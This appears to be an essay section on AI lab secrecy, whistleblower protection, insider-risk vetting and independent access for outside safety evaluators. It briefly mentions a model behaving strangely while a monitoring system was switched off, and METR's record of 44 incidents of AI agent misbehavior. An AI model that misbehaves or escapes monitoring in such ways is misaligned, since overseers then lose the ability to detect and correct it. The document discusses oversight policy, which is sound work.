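Outside evaluators who work with several developers can carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a security risk, because an evaluator might reveal one company's methods to another. But the same evaluator may also be the first to notice that two companies have the same dangerous problem. A contract could forbid her to reveal methods and still allow her to warn both companies.

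Safety researchers sometimes choose secrecy themselves. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on the theory of AI safety, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to publish them. It worried that some results could speed up the development of dangerous AI. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they were safe to publish. In December 2020, MIRI reported that its main private research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their focus.

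MIRI's secrecy did not necessarily cause its research to fail, since most ambitious research fails. But few outsiders could point out mistakes early, and other researchers could learn little from what went wrong. It is just as hard to tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm without knowing what MIRI withheld.

How much a policy of keeping results private holds back safety work depends on how often someone reviews those results. Suppose a safety group has 100 results, five of which could help someone build a dangerous model. If it publishes nothing, it withholds 95 harmless results to keep those five private. At two days per result, one researcher could review them all in 200 working days, or about a year, which would probably be worthwhile for most groups.

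### Warnings from inside

A company that shares little with outsiders depends more on its own staff to speak up. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements. The following month, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

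California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. But these protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across the same danger may have less protection.

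Compartments can also divide the evidence of a problem between employees. One employee may know that a model behaved strangely during a test, while another knows that someone had switched off a monitoring system that day. A third person has to be able to receive both reports and investigate everything behind them. If that person works for the manager responsible for the problem, employees have good reason to stay silent.

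An employee who takes a company's secrets to a newspaper today mostly risks losing her job and being sued, although stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. If the government classified frontier models, she would face a greater risk of prison for revealing information about them. Intelligence officers can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it on to congressional committees cleared to hear it. A similar channel for AI would need people who can both understand the technical evidence and keep it secret.

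The public has to rely on what companies choose to publish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies. Their grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-, with six at D+ or lower, and four companies failed on governance and accountability. Low grades may partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since graders can give little credit for careful work done in private. But the public can't tell a company that does such work from a careless one. Similarly, the IAEA's advisers in 1986 got their information about the Chernobyl accident mainly from the government responsible for the reactor.

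### Remedies and the evidence for them

A company could keep safety researchers from being locked out by vetting its interpretability and testing staff for the enclaves by default when it hires them, instead of making each one argue for access later. Under the SL5 draft's escort rule, 30 interpretability researchers without top-tier vetting would need 30 of a company's 50 custodians to escort them every day.

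But each researcher the company clears is also another possible spy. If one employee in 2,000 is a spy and the company can't tell which, the chance that a group of 50 custodians includes at least one is about 2.5 percent. Adding 30 safety researchers raises it to about 3.9 percent, or more if a foreign service targets those posts. The company can limit the added risk by letting the researchers run approved tools on the weights but not copy anything. The Navy's record and Feynman's story both support giving people who work with a hazard the knowledge to recognize it, though neither shows how many people an AI company should clear.

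Outsiders could work in secure rooms at the company. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use on-site document rooms, escorts, vetted visitors and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators can also study a model's internals through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. More advanced technical methods would let them run tests without seeing the company's secrets, but these are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

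The visits to OpenAI are good evidence that such access can work. For a protected model, giving each of five visitors an escort for 20 working days would take up a tenth of 50 custodians' time that month, which a company could manage a few times a year. But a secure room doesn't make the investigation independent, because the company still decides which records to bring into it. The visitors would need the right to choose their own samples, and neither side should be able to end the work quietly. METR has asked for something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehavior by AI agents and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and study the training data.

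A legal duty to disclose hazards would help when a company has a commercial reason to keep quiet about them. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and tells every operator about accidents and near misses. It keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, so operators can speak fairly openly. Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades, although stricter regulation and better equipment also contributed. Nobody has tested a similar duty on frontier AI companies.

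Such a duty could cover what went wrong and how to recognize it, without covering the training method. Feynman made a similar distinction when he explained neutrons but not the bomb. Some warnings would still help an attacker, such as one describing a safeguard flaw that companies have not yet fixed, so these should go first to a small group of vetted recipients. Chernobyl also suggests that sending a warning isn't enough. Each company that receives one should have to record what it did in response, and a regulator should be able to stop it from using the model until it has dealt with the danger.
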